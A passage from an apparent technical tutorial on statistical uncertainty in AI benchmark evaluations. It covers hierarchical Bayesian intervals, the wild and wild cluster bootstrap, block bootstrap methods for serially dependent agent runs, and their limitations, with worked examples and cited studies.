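$$\theta_t\sim\mathrm{Beta}\big(d\theta,\;d(1-\theta)\big)$$

A large d puts all sources close to θ. The intraclass correlation in this model is ρ = 1/(1 + d), so d = 1 means ρ = 0.5. The prior for θ is uniform, and the prior for d is a Gamma(1, 1) distribution, which has an average of 1. The computation is short:

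1. Draw 10,000 pairs of θ and d from the priors.
2. For each pair, compute the probability of the observed number of right answers in every source.
3. Draw from the 10,000 values of θ with replacement, in proportion to those probabilities.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

For the dataset of four passages, this model gives an interval from about 23% to 88%. That is still very wide, but far more useful than −21% to 138%. Part of the improvement is uncontroversial, because the model keeps the interval between 0% and 100%. The rest depends on the priors and the assumed shape of the distribution of passages. A prior that ruled out correlation within passages would give 32% to 81% from the same data, and four passages are too few to show which prior is better.

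In simulations with related questions, this was the only method Bowyer and colleagues tested that had the right coverage at every sample size. But they generated the data from the same model and priors that they used for the analysis, which guarantees that a Bayesian interval has the right coverage on average. Coverage remained close to ideal when they also tried data in which the true accuracy was usually high, usually low or fixed at a particular value, but those tests kept the Gamma(1, 1) distribution for d.

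The prior for d matters most when there are few sources, and this one strongly favors high correlations. It gives a 63% chance that ρ exceeds 0.5 and only about a 0.01% chance that ρ is below 0.1. That may suit templates in GSM-Symbolic, where ρ was about 0.74, but not repositories in SWE-bench, where the typical value was 0.034. Only about one of the 10,000 pairs in step 1 would have a ρ below 0.1, so the procedure would have almost no suitable candidates for data like these. An evaluator with such data should use a prior that allows much larger values of d.

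Earlier results are a natural basis for such a prior. A hierarchical model could use a prior for ρ centered on the pilot estimate, with a spread that reflects how much ρ varied among earlier systems. The interval would then include the uncertainty about ρ, whereas widening a naive interval with a borrowed ρ treats the pilot estimate as exact. The new data could also correct a poor starting value. The coverage of these intervals would need to be checked separately, because the results for pilot-based widening may not apply to them.

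Priors are also a practical obstacle. Arawjo notes that users find them hard to specify and that many Bayesian methods need more computation, though evalstats uses a Bayesian interval for differences between ratings on a short scale. Bowyer and colleagues answer that even their largest model took about 0.2 seconds, which is negligible compared with running an evaluation. They prefer broad priors because strong ones can introduce bias. However, a prior that is broad for the overall accuracy can still restrict the correlation, as the prior for d does.

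Hierarchical models become more attractive as evaluations gain levels. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) developed HiBayES, a framework for evaluations that combine small samples, nested tasks and random model outputs. But the analyst has to decide which levels depend on each other. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) treats broad domains such as coding and law as independent, on the grounds that they need different skills, and treats subdomains within each as dependent. That choice is debatable, because a strong coding score is some evidence that a model is capable in general and will therefore also do well on legal questions.

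All these methods need source labels, which many benchmarks lack. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn and Gray, 2026) infers the groups from the prompts. The method converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and builds a hierarchical model in which prompts with similar embeddings form clusters. In tests on benchmarks of resistance to adversarial prompts, which often contain many variants of the same attack, the model recovered the cluster structure consistently and reduced the average error of the performance estimates by 4% to 73%.

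A smaller average error doesn't establish that 95% intervals contain the true value 95% of the time. Similar wording is also an imperfect guide to shared sources. Two prompts may be similar because one paraphrases the other, or only because both cover the same topic, and topics may be part of a fixed mix, as subjects and difficulty levels were in the MATH-500 experiment. Two coding tasks can also depend on the same repository without sharing any words. Inferred clusters are most useful when dependence comes mainly from paraphrases and templates and nobody recorded which prompt came from which.

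## Unequal noise and the wild bootstrap

Some items can be noisier than others even when no two share a source. Whether this heteroscedasticity causes problems depends on how the analysis weights the items.

### When the usual standard error fails

For a plain average of independent items, unequal noise doesn't make the usual standard error too short. Let item i have a true success rate μ_i and a noise variance σ_i², and suppose a repetition would use the same n items. The true variance of the score is then Σσ_i²/n². The usual formula computes the sum of squared deviations, Σ(s_i − s̄)², and divides it by n(n − 1). That sum equals Σs_i² − ns̄². The first term is on average Σ(σ_i² + μ_i²), and the second is on average Σσ_i²/n + nμ̄². Subtracting and dividing gives

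$$\mathrm{E}\big[\mathrm{SE}^2\big]=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i\sigma_i^2+\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_i(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2$$

The first part is the true variance, however unevenly the noise is spread over the items. The second part can't be negative, so for a fixed list of items the interval is either right or too long. If repeating the evaluation would draw new items, the interval should include the variation in the second part, so the formula is right.

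This works because every item has the same weight, so only the average noise matters. If item i has weight a_i instead, the estimate has variance Σa_i²σ_i², so noise in heavily weighted items counts for more.

In a hypothetical evaluation with 90 short tasks and 10 long ones, an agent solves 99% of the short tasks (a variance of 0.0099 per task) and 50% of the long ones (0.25). The correct standard error for the gap between the two success rates is √(0.0099/90 + 0.25/10), or 15.8 percentage points. The textbook t test instead uses the average variance across all 100 tasks, about 0.034, and gets √(0.034 × (1/90 + 1/10)), or 6.1 points. A 95% interval based on that figure contains the true gap only about 55% of the time. With 90 long tasks and 10 short ones, the pooled standard error is too large, at 15.8 points instead of 6.1. With 50 of each, the two methods give the same standard error.

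Ordinary regression has the same fault, because regressing the scores on an indicator for long tasks gives this gap as the slope. Weighted scores have it too. If a benchmark gives the short and the long tasks half the total weight each, the score is the average of the two success rates. Its standard error is half that of the gap, so the correct value is 7.9 points, while the pooled formula gives 3.1.

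A heteroscedasticity-robust standard error accounts for unequal noise by replacing each σ_i² with the item's own squared residual, e_i², which gives √(Σa_i²e_i²). It needs many items to be reliable. The clustered standard error applies the same idea to the residual totals of whole sources, so it needs many sources.

### Keeping the residuals in place

A simple way to bootstrap a regression is to fit the line, shuffle the residuals among the observations and refit. This hands the noise of the long tasks to the short ones, which repeats the pooling error. The wild bootstrap leaves every residual where it arose:

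1. Fit the model, and record each observation's fitted value ŷ_i and residual e_i.
2. Draw a random weight v_i for each observation from a distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
3. Create the artificial scores y_i* = ŷ_i + v_i e_i.
4. Refit the model to the artificial scores and record the result.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times. The standard deviation of the results is the standard error.

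Because the random multipliers have mean 0 and variance 1, each artificial score is centered on its fitted value and has variance e_i², so noisier observations also vary more in the artificial data.

The ordinary bootstrap, which draws whole tasks with replacement, also handles unequal noise. But the number of long tasks varies from draw to draw, usually between 7 and 13, while the wild bootstrap always keeps all ten. The difference matters most when a regression depends on a few unusual tasks.

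The artificial scores can take values that real scores can't. If the agent fails a short task with a fitted value of 0.99, the residual is −0.99, and a weight of −1 turns the score into 1.98. This doesn't harm the standard error. A more serious limitation is that if the agent passes every task, all the residuals are zero, so the interval has zero width, as it does with the ordinary bootstrap.

For a plain average, the wild bootstrap gives exactly the same variance as the ordinary one. The fitted value is s̄ for every item, so the average of the artificial scores is

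$$\bar s^{*}=\bar s+\frac{1}{n}\sum_i v_i\,(s_i-\bar s)$$

The weights are independent and have variance 1, so the variance of s̄* is Σ(s_i − s̄)²/n². The ordinary bootstrap averages n independent draws from the observed scores, each with variance Σ(s_i − s̄)²/n, so its mean has the same variance as s̄*. The wild bootstrap is therefore worth using only for statistics other than the mean.

One such case is a statistic that would take a lot of computation to recalculate. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, want a confidence interval for the score of a system whose developer has searched for a good prompt. Their method, SIREN, takes a shortlist of prompts from the search and repeatedly splits a fresh set of test items in two. It uses one part to weight the prompts and the other to measure the resulting score. An item can therefore affect the estimate directly,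 through its score, and indirectly, by changing the prompts' weights.

SIREN uses a linear approximation to compute each item's total contribution once, then repeatedly multiplies the contributions by random normal weights. No draw needs a new search or model call. In each draw, an item has the same weight for every system and search budget being compared, which preserves the correlation between their scores. Different items have independent weights, so if several questions share a passage, the interval is likely to be too narrow unless those questions also share a weight.

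### Which random weights to use

Many distributions have mean 0 and variance 1. Four are common:

| Weights | Values | Third moment | Fourth moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rademacher | −1 or 1, equally likely | 0 | 1 |
| Mammen | −0.618 (72.4% of the time) or 1.618 (27.6%) | 1 | 2 |
| Webb | ±0.707, ±1 or ±1.225, all equally likely | 0 | 1.17 |
| Normal | any number | 0 | 3 |

C. F. J. Wu proposed multiplying residuals by such weights in a 1986 paper on resampling in regression. In 1988, Regina Liu showed that weights with a third moment of 1 can make the approximation more accurate, because they give the artificial noise the same skewness as the residuals. Enno Mammen used the two-point distribution in the table, which meets that condition, in a 1993 paper on linear models with many variables.

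Rademacher weights lose the skewness but preserve the fourth moment, which reflects how often extreme values occur. No weight distribution can preserve both, because the fourth moment of the weights is always at least 1 plus the square of their third moment. Rademacher weights also can produce only 2ⁿ different artificial datasets from n weights, which is plenty for 100 items but only 16 for four sources that each have one weight. Matthew Webb's six-point distribution addresses this shortage.

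### One weight for each source

Giving each item its own weight destroys the correlation between items from the same source, just as drawing items one at a time does. Standard errors that allow for unequal noise but ignore clustering can still be far too small. Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004) invented state laws and estimated their effects using over 500,000 observations of US earnings. With standard errors that allowed for heteroscedasticity but not for clustering, they found a significant effect more than 67% of the time, instead of the expected 5%, even though the average correlation within clusters was only about 0.032.

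The wild cluster bootstrap gives all observations from one source the same weight. For a plain average, the resulting variance is the sum of the squared residual totals divided by n². This is the uncorrected clustered formula, which is too small when there are few sources. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008), in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, therefore bootstrapped a t statistic instead of a standard error, and their preferred version imposes the hypothesis under test on the artificial data. To test whether a model's true score is μ₀:

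1. Compute t = (s̄ − μ₀)/SE, where SE is the clustered standard error.
2. Compute each item's deviation from μ₀, rather than from s̄.
3. Draw one weight v_c for each source, and give each item in it the artificial score μ₀ + v_c(s_i − μ₀).
4. Compute t* from the artificial scores in the same way as t.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4. The p-value is the share of draws in which t* is at least as far from zero as t.

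The hypothesis is true in the artificial data by construction, so the t* values show how large t tends to be when μ₀ is correct. If μ₀ is the true score, deviations from μ₀ have the right size, but residuals around s̄ would be too small.

With Rademacher weights and sources of equal size, the procedure just flips the signs of the deviations at random. In the dataset of four passages, the model got 3, 3, 0 and 1 of three questions right. Suppose the hypothesis is that accuracy is 25%, as expected from guessing among four options. The expected number of right answers per passage is then 0.75, so the deviations are 2.25, 2.25, −0.75 and 0.25, which add up to 4. Flipping signs doesn't change the squares of the deviations, so t* is at least as large as t in absolute value exactly when the new sum is at least 4 or at most −4. Six of the 16 ways to assign the signs meet this condition, so the p-value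 is 6/16, or 0.375.

### Turning the test into an interval

To get a 95% interval, the analyst inverts the test by repeating it for every possible μ₀ and keeping the values with a p-value above 0.05. In practice, software searches for the two points where the p-value crosses 0.05.

With four sources, the test can't reject any accuracy at the 5% level, so the 95% interval runs from 0% to 100%. Leaving all the signs alone reproduces t, and flipping all of them gives −t, so at least two of the 16 sign patterns always give a statistic at least as large as t in absolute value. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/16, or 0.125. In this dataset, even the 80% interval runs from 0% to 100%, because a p-value below 0.2 would require all four passage averages to lie on the same side of μ₀, and they range from 0% to 100%.

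Webb weights allow 1,296 combinations instead of 16, which makes smaller p-values possible, but they don't add any data. They give a p-value of 0.11 for the hypothesis that the model's true accuracy is zero. Seven right answers already rule out that hypothesis, but the test doesn't use the fact that scores can't be negative.

With G sources, the smallest possible p-value from Rademacher weights is 2/2^G. This is 0.0625 for five sources and 0.031 for six, so a 95% interval needs at least six sources to be informative. If the six are equal in size, the interval runs from the lowest source average to the highest. The limit doesn't matter with larger numbers of sources. For example, Tang and colleagues used the same sign-flipping method on 22 chains of shopping sessions in the test of visual memory, and the smallest possible p-value there is about one in two million.

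Sign flipping gives exact p-values if each source is as likely to fall a given amount above the true score as below it. Safety tests often violate this condition, for example when most attack templates never succeed and a few succeed often. *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* (2023) proves that when source totals have infinite variance, the Rademacher version fails to converge to the right answer, however many sources there are. Scores between 0 and 1 can produce such totals only if source sizes are extremely uneven, so that one source may be far larger than all the others.

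### False alarms in simulations

A test at the 5% level should reject a true hypothesis 5% of the time, so the confidence interval formed by inverting the test should cover the true value 95% of the time. Cameron and colleagues found that standard clustered tests can reject too often when there are five to thirty clusters. In their simulations, the bootstrap could lower a 10% rejection rate to the intended 5%.

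Economists sometimes assumed that about 42 clusters were enough for the standard test. James MacKinnon and Matthew Webb showed in *Wild Bootstrap Inference for Wildly Different Cluster Sizes* (2017) that this doesn't hold when the clusters differ in size. A programming error affected the correlations in the published tables, so the figures below come from the corrected version in the paper's *Online Appendix* (MacKinnon and Webb, 2019). Each simulated dataset had 2,000 observations, a correlation of 0.1 within clusters and an explanatory variable that was constant within each cluster. The sizes of the unequal clusters were proportional to US state populations.

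| Clusters | Standard clustered t test | t test with an effective number of clusters | Wild cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, equal | 6.7% | 5.4% | 5.0% |
| 50, unequal | 9.3% | 2.8% | 5.1% |
| 100, equal | 5.9% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| 100, unequal | 7.3% | 3.3% | 5.0% |

With stronger correlation, the standard test's rejection rate for 50 unequal clusters rose to almost 11%, while the bootstrap's never exceeded 5.3%. Adjusting the degrees of freedom for unequal cluster sizes overcorrected.

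The bootstrap does much worse when a comparison depends on very few clusters. Suppose an evaluator tries a new prompt on some of 50 equally large repositories and keeps the old prompt on the rest. In simulations of this kind of design, MacKinnon and Webb found that the test worked extremely well if between about 7 and 43 clusters received the treatment. With only one or two, it rejected the hypothesis of no effect far too rarely, and in the most extreme cases never. This happens because imposing that hypothesis pushes the entire effect into the residuals of the treated repository. Flipping the sign of those residuals then produces an equally large effect in the opposite direction, so the real t statistic never looks unusual. Using ordinary residuals instead makes the test reject too often. In designs with 12, 20 or 32 unequal clusters and a single treated one, it rejected a true hypothesis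 well over 20% of the time.

Twelve clusters can be enough if the comparison is balanced. In one experiment with 12 clusters of 8 to 146 observations, rejection rates were between 5.3% and 5.5% when five to eight clusters were treated. But the test can be unreliable even when equal numbers of clusters are treated and untreated. In another experiment, 20 of 40 clusters were treated, and the test became unreliable as one treated cluster grew to contain most of the treated observations.

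These results come from particular simulated designs. Canay, Santos and Shaikh (2021) studied what theory can guarantee for the wild cluster bootstrap when the number of clusters stays small while each cluster grows. According to *Randomization Inference* (2024), theirs is the only known analysis of the method in that setting. They connected the method to sign-flipping tests and found conditions under which it rejects a true hypothesis no more often than intended. The conditions are restrictive because the explanatory variables must have similar distributions in every cluster. A regression of scores on task length would violate them if one repository had only ten-minute tasks and another had tasks ranging from a minute to a week.

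A plain average has no explanatory variables, so this condition isn't a problem for a single score. The harder requirement is that the source averages be distributed symmetrically. Adding tasks to each repository can't make the differences between repositories symmetric, although it can make the noise in each repository's average approximately normal.

### A leaderboard under three kinds of resampling

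The top system on a leaderboard has usually been lucky as well as good, and *SOTA or Luck?* estimates how much this luck inflates the leaders' scores. Its February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified covers 173 systems and 500 tasks, with two systems tied for first at 79.2%. The study repeatedly draws 268 tasks, ranks the systems on them and measures how far the winner's score on them exceeds its original score. It then rescales this excess to 500 tasks. Drawing fewer than 500 tasks avoids a known failure of the ordinary bootstrap when several systems are nearly tied.

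The estimated inflation was 1.12 points for first place and averaged 0.90 across the two tied places. Subtracting that average lowers both leaders to 78.3%. Seven of the 13 increases in the record during 2025 were smaller than the estimated inflation. The study checked the method on 14 benchmarks by choosing a winner on half the tasks and rescoring it on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

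The study also calculates an interval for each system's rank and groups systems whose intervals share a rank. To see whether shared repositories affect the results, it compares three schemes. Pooled resampling draws tasks from the whole benchmark, and stratified resampling draws them within repositories to hold the mix roughly constant. The third scheme is a wild cluster bootstrap with Webb weights. It multiplies each repository's residual totals by one random weight, the same for all systems, and adds the result to the observed scores. Because the aim is to rank the systems again rather than to test one of them, this scheme imposes no null hypothesis.

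| SWE-bench version | Repositories | Inflation of first place, in points (pooled / stratified / wild cluster) | Systems in the leading group (pooled / stratified / wild cluster) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 12 | 1.12 / 1.20 / 1.16 | 13 / 12 / 4 |
| Bash-only | 12 | 1.09 / 1.21 / 0.86 | 6 / 6 / 4 |
| Multimodal | 12 | 0.94 / 0.82 / 0.84 | 5 / 5 / 5 |
| Multilingual | 41 | 1.50 / 1.23 / 1.72 | 9 / 8 / 7 |
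| Pro | 11 | 0.87 / 0.87 / 0.54 | 4 / 4 / 3 |

The leading group on Verified shrinks from 13 systems to four under the wild cluster bootstrap, but this doesn't show that allowing for shared repositories makes the ranking more certain, because the schemes aren't directly comparable. Scores from 268 tasks are about 1.37 times as noisy as scores from 500, which widens the rank intervals, while the wild cluster bootstrap adds noise at the scale of all 500 tasks. It also uses uncorrected residual totals, which are too small when a few repositories dominate, and Django alone supplies nearly half of the tasks in Verified. Both features shrink the leading group regardless of how similar the tasks in a repository are.

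The same difference in scale affects the comparison of inflation estimates, which *SOTA or Luck?* describes as nearly unchanged on Verified. Under pooled resampling, the estimate fell steadily as tasks per draw increased, from 1.91 points with 12 tasks to 1.12 with 268. It would probably be even lower with all 500, and the wild cluster estimate of 1.16 would then be an increase. A fair comparison would run both schemes at the same scale.

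The third-placed system, which scored 78.8%, came first in 33.8% of the wild cluster draws, more often than either leader. Both leaders use Claude 4.5 Opus, so they probably do well on the same repositories and split first place in draws that favor those repositories.

The results changed more on a separate benchmark of telecom customer service, where clustering the 114 scenarios by three types of issue raised the estimated inflation from 0.18 to 1.05 points and cut the leader's share of first places from 94.3% to 75.5%. The study reports this only as a sensitivity check, because three clusters are too few. If telecom support always involves the same three types of issue, they are strata rather than clusters.

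### A p-value of 1.00 for a large effect

A wild cluster bootstrap can also fail in a way that is easy to notice. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) studied 3.2 million interactions on ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* to see whether chatbots had changed how students work. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require manipulating a graph. After ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 2.8% per quarter relative to graph problems, or 26.9% over eleven quarters.

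Clustering by topic, clustering by both topic and quarter, and randomly relabeling the problems all gave p-values below 0.001, but the wild cluster bootstrap gave 1.00. It also gave 1.00 for high-school students, and 0.496 for response times on unsupervised placement tests, where the other methods again gave values below 0.001.

Rismanchian and colleagues report the conflict and set the wild cluster results aside. They explain that the model's adjustment for each quarter absorbs almost all the variation in the variable of interest, leaving almost none for the random weights to act on. This explanation is hard to accept because the adjustment removes only what word and graph problems have in common in a quarter. Of the 334 college topics in the raw data, 134 were word problems, so the contrast between the two types remains, and the regression estimated it precisely. This is also not a case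 of too few treated clusters.

The t statistic for college students was about −6. A p-value of 1.00 means that nearly every artificial dataset generated with no effect produced a statistic at least that far from zero. With hundreds of topics split so evenly between the two types, such values should almost never occur. An error in the bootstrap setup is a more likely explanation, and a histogram of the t* values would help confirm it.

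The relabeling test doesn't depend on the bootstrap, so the main finding is probably safe. But the study also treats one wild cluster result as informative, a p-value of 0.995 for supervised tests, where the other methods found no effect either. This result doesn't support the absence of an effect, because the same procedure gives a p-value of 1.00 even for a large effect.

The wild cluster bootstrap didn't converge when the study used logistic regression to analyze whether students later answered retention questions correctly. Evaluators who fit logistic regressions to pass-or-fail results face the same difficulty, because multiplying residuals by random weights produces outcomes that are neither 0 nor 1. Newer versions of the method avoid this by applying the weights to each source's contribution to the equations that determine the fitted coefficients, so they don't need to create artificial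 outcomes.

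## Ordered data and the block bootstrap

The clustered standard error doesn't depend on the order of the items within a source, because the formula uses only the source's total. But some evaluation data has a meaningful order. Serial dependence is correlation that depends on how far apart two observations are in a sequence, and it is usually strongest between neighbors.

The steps of a long agent run are serially dependent because each step builds on earlier ones. Repeated queries to an online model can also be serially dependent if the service changes during the evaluation. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) notes that providers can change how they batch, compress or route requests even when the customer has fixed the model version. In a monitoring log, one outage can affect hundreds of consecutive entries. Forecast evaluations often use overlapping windows, and two 80-step windows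 that start one step apart share 79 steps.

### What 300 dependent steps are worth

Let r_k be the correlation between observations k steps apart, also called the autocorrelation at lag k. If it is the same throughout the series and every observation has variance σ², the exact variance of an average becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar s)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Big[1+2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\Big(1-\frac{k}{n}\Big)r_k\Big]$$

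The factor in brackets is the design effect of serial dependence.

Suppose a monitor checks 300 steps of one agent run and finds 60% of them acceptable. Neighboring steps have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further step, to 0.25, 0.125 and so on. These correlations add up to 1, so the design effect is almost exactly 3, and the 300 steps carry about as much information as 100 independent ones. The correct 95% interval is ±9.6 points. The naive interval is ±5.5 points and would cover the true rate only about 74% of the time.

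The design effect depends on the correlations at all lags, not just the first. If only immediate neighbors were correlated, the design effect would be 2 instead of 3. If the correlation were 0.9 at lag one and shrank by 10% with each additional lag, the 300 steps would give about as much information as 16 independent ones.

The same formula applies to overlapping windows. If the errors at individual steps are independent, the averages of two overlapping h-step windows that start k steps apart have a correlation of 1 − k/h. The design effect is then about h, so 15,000 overlapping windows of 80 steps give about as much information as 190 non-overlapping ones.

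### Resampling blocks

The ordinary bootstrap draws observations one at a time, which destroys their order. Künsch (1989), in *The Jackknife and the Bootstrap for General Stationary Observations*, proposed drawing blocks of consecutive observations instead. With n observations and a block length of b, the moving-block bootstrap works like this:

1. List all n − b + 1 blocks of b consecutive observations. The blocks overlap.
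2. Draw blocks at random with replacement until they contain at least n observations.
3. Join the blocks in the order drawn, and drop any observations beyond the nth.
4. Recompute the score on this artificial series.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times, and use the spread of the results as in any other bootstrap.

Take a run of six steps with scores 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and a block length of three. The four possible blocks have averages of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and each artificial series joins two of them. The standard error is 0.264, compared with 0.204 for the ordinary bootstrap. (Six steps are far too few for a real analysis.)

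The first and last observations appear in only one of the four blocks, while the third and fourth appear in three. Doumèche, Bach and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting time series with constraints* that this imbalance can shift the average of the bootstrap results away from the observed score. The circular bootstrap removes the imbalance by joining the end of the series to the beginning, so a block that starts near the end can continue from the first observation. Zhou and Lahiri note that every observation then has the same chance of selection. Joining the ends also makes the last and first observations artificial neighbors, but this matters little in a long series.

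Both versions also create a break after every b observations, so the artificial series isn't stationary, meaning that its statistical behavior isn't the same at every position. Politis and Romano solved this in *The stationary bootstrap* (1994) by making the block lengths random:

1. Start at a randomly chosen observation.
2. With probability 1 − 1/b, take the next observation in the original series, going back to the first after the last.
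3. Otherwise, jump to a new randomly chosen observation.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the artificial series has n observations.

The blocks have an average length of b, and a break is equally likely at every position. Politis and White (2004), in *Automatic Block-Length Selection for the Dependent Bootstrap*, report that this method is less sensitive to a poor choice of b, but its variance estimates are noisier. They calculated that the best achievable mean squared error was two to three times as high as for the circular bootstrap, but Nordman (2009) found an error in the theory behind that calculation. With the correction, it is about 31% higher.

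An analyst comparing two models should resample the same blocks for both. Doumèche and colleagues compare two forecasts of electricity demand by resampling their paired errors and recomputing the relative difference in average error each time. They advise against checking whether two separate intervals overlap, because that test too often misses real differences.

### Choosing the block length

Short blocks cut through too many correlated pairs, which makes the interval too narrow. Long blocks preserve the correlations, but the series contains few of them, so the estimate is noisy. It also becomes too small on average, for the same reason as with few sources. In the 300-step example, the average variance estimate depends on the block length as follows:

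| Block length | Average variance estimate, as a share of the correct variance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 9 | 83% |
| 30 | 86% |
| 100 | 66% |

Blocks of nine are the better choice. Blocks of 30 do slightly better on average, but they raise the typical random error of the variance estimate from about 20% to 37%.

Künsch's theory requires the block length to grow with n while its share of the series shrinks to zero. Politis and White give a more precise result. Let γ_k be the covariance at lag k, V the sum of γ_k over all positive and negative lags, and G the same sum with each term multiplied by |k|. For long series, the estimate of V has a bias of about −G/b and a variance of about (4/3)V²b/n. The block length that minimizes the mean squared error is

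$$b=\Big(\frac{3G^2}{2V^2}\Big)^{1/3}n^{1/3}$$

This gives nine for the 300 steps. A series eight times as long would need blocks only twice as long.

Since G and V are unknown, Politis and White estimate them from the data:

1. Plot the autocorrelations and find the lag m after which they are all close to zero.
2. Estimate G and V from the covariances up to lag 2m. Give full weight to lags up to m, then reduce the weight steadily to zero at 2m.
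3. Put the estimates into the formula for b. For the stationary bootstrap, shorten the result by about 13%.

*Correction to "Automatic Block-Length Selection for the Dependent Bootstrap"* (Patton, Politis and White, 2009) reports simulations rerun after Nordman's discovery. The rule's average choice was within 14% of the best block length in every setting. But even a good block length didn't give accurate intervals in short series with strong dependence. At a lag-one correlation of 0.7, the circular bootstrap's average variance estimate was 74% of the correct value with 200 observations and 85% with 800.

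Knowing how fast the block length b should grow with the series length n is not enough to choose b, because the constant multiplying that rate also matters. Doumèche and colleagues set b to n^(1/4), rounded down, which has theoretical advantages for approximating the distribution of an average in long series. For the 300 steps, this rule gives blocks of four, and the variance estimate is on average about a third too small.

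*AIDA* (2026), a registry of AI service outages, estimates how blockchain activity changes during outages. It resamples whole calendar weeks and repeats the main checks with 14-day blocks. The authors acknowledge that even these blocks don't remove all the dependence, because outages in different weeks can share the same reference period. *Spectral Similarity Weights for Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses blocks of 20 test points and warns that its intervals are too narrow if the dependence lasts longer than that.

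A series with few blocks has the same problems as an evaluation with few sources. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026), which models AI innovation and the public response to it, computes intervals from 12 months of test data with three-month blocks. Only four such blocks fit into that period, so the intervals are probably too narrow even if the quarters are independent.

When a standard error is based on only a few blocks, using a t distribution instead of a normal one can reduce false alarms. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, test whether forecast ranges meant to contain 90% of outcomes have a hit rate that differs from 90% by more than chance. They simulated two kinds of series, using 512 observations to set the range and 512 to test it. A test that assumed independence gave false alarms 14% and 31% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. A standard error based on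 eight blocks reduced these rates to 10.5% and 12.9%. Replacing the normal critical value with a slightly enlarged one from a t distribution with seven degrees of freedom reduced them to 4.8% and 6.2%.

### Formulas and random weights

For a plain average, a formula gives nearly the same result as the moving-block bootstrap. Economists call it a heteroscedasticity- and autocorrelation-consistent (HAC) standard error, and the most common version comes from Newey and West (1987):

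$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{HAC}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\Big[\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{k=1}^{b-1}\Big(1-\frac{k}{b}\Big)\hat\gamma_k\Big]}$$

Here γ̂_k is the sum of the products of residuals k steps apart, divided by n. Pairs of observations count less as the distance between them grows, and pairs at least b steps apart don't count at all. For the six-step run with b = 3, the formula gives 0.264, exactly the same as the block bootstrap. In general the two results differ slightly because of the observations near the ends.

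The dependent wild bootstrap, which Xiaofeng Shao introduced in 2010, adapts the wild bootstrap's random weights to ordered data. According to *Robust Two-Sample Inference under Serial Dependence* (2025), the covariance between two weights depends on their distance in time. Nearby residuals therefore tend to keep or change their signs together. If a(k) is the covariance between weights k steps apart and e_t is the residual at step t, the variance of the artificial average is

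$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar s^{*})=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_t\sum_u a(|t-u|)\,e_t\,e_u$$

This is the HAC formula with a(k) in place of 1 − k/b. *Two-Point Dependent Wild Bootstrap for Weakly Dependent Estimating Equations* (Nishi and Yamagata, 2026) shows that the match is exact for a wide class of statistics, including regression coefficients.

Shao's weights are usually correlated normal variables. Nishi and Yamagata also construct dependent weights that take only two values. In the simplest case, they generate a correlated normal series and replace each value with its sign, 1 or −1. A correlation of 0.5 in the normal series becomes a correlation of 1/3 between the signs. In their simulations, these weights generally kept the false alarm rate closer to the intended rate than Mammen or normal weights did.

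*bootUR* (2020), a software package for time series, includes a simpler version that gives all observations in a block the same weight and different blocks independent weights. This amounts to a wild cluster bootstrap with blocks of time as the clusters. *An Online Bootstrap for Time Series* (2023) describes another variant, which uses correlated positive weights divided by their average.

The dependent wild bootstrap is convenient when observations have irregular gaps, because its weights can depend on actual time rather than position. Like the HAC formula, it still requires choosing how far the dependence extends. If the chosen range is too short, all three methods give intervals that are too narrow, so agreement between them provides little reassurance that the intervals are wide enough.

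### Stuck agents, drifting services and arbitrary file orders

Block methods assume that the series is stationary and that distant parts of it are nearly independent. An agent that gets stuck violates both assumptions. Suppose it completes the first 30 of 300 steps correctly, then gets stuck after a mistake and fails the other 270. Its success rate is 10%, and a moving-block bootstrap gives an interval of about ±9 points with blocks of nine steps and ±12 with blocks of 30.

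Another run might avoid the mistake and get all 300 steps right. If half of all runs do, the average success rate is 55%, far outside both intervals. No block length can fix this, because a single run contains no information about how often agents avoid the mistake. The intervals don't describe a longer version of the same run either, since the agent would keep failing and its success rate would fall toward zero.

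A service that changes partway through an evaluation causes a similar problem. Suppose it answers 80% of the first 500 queries correctly and 60% of the next 500, with no other dependence. The overall score is 70%, with a true standard error of about 1.4 points. The moving-block bootstrap estimates the standard error as 1.7 points with blocks of ten and 3.4 with blocks of 100, because it treats a single change as a fluctuation that could recur in either direction. Reporting the two periods separately is more informative. Żatuchin recommends testing for drift by comparing the distributions of results from separate time windows, although the usual tests assume independent observations and can flag slow fluctuations as lasting change.

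Żatuchin also recommends block resampling for repeated queries, partly because each token in a response depends on the tokens before it. But this dependence doesn't make separate responses correlated. If the service is stable and keeps no state between calls, repeated answers to one prompt are independent observations of how the model responds to that prompt, so the ordinary bootstrap is enough.

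In most benchmarks, the order of items in the file has no meaning. Take the earlier example of 100 passages with five questions each, where the model gets a passage's questions either all right or all wrong. The correct standard error is 4 points. If the file lists the questions passage by passage, a moving-block bootstrap with blocks of five gives about 3.3 points, because most blocks straddle two passages. After a random shuffle, it gives about 1.8 points, the same as the naive formula. The difference is an artifact of the file order, since the data and the score haven't changed. The cluster bootstrap gives about 4 points for either order. If the evaluator suspects drift in the service, the relevant order is the order in which the queries ran.

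### When there are many trajectories

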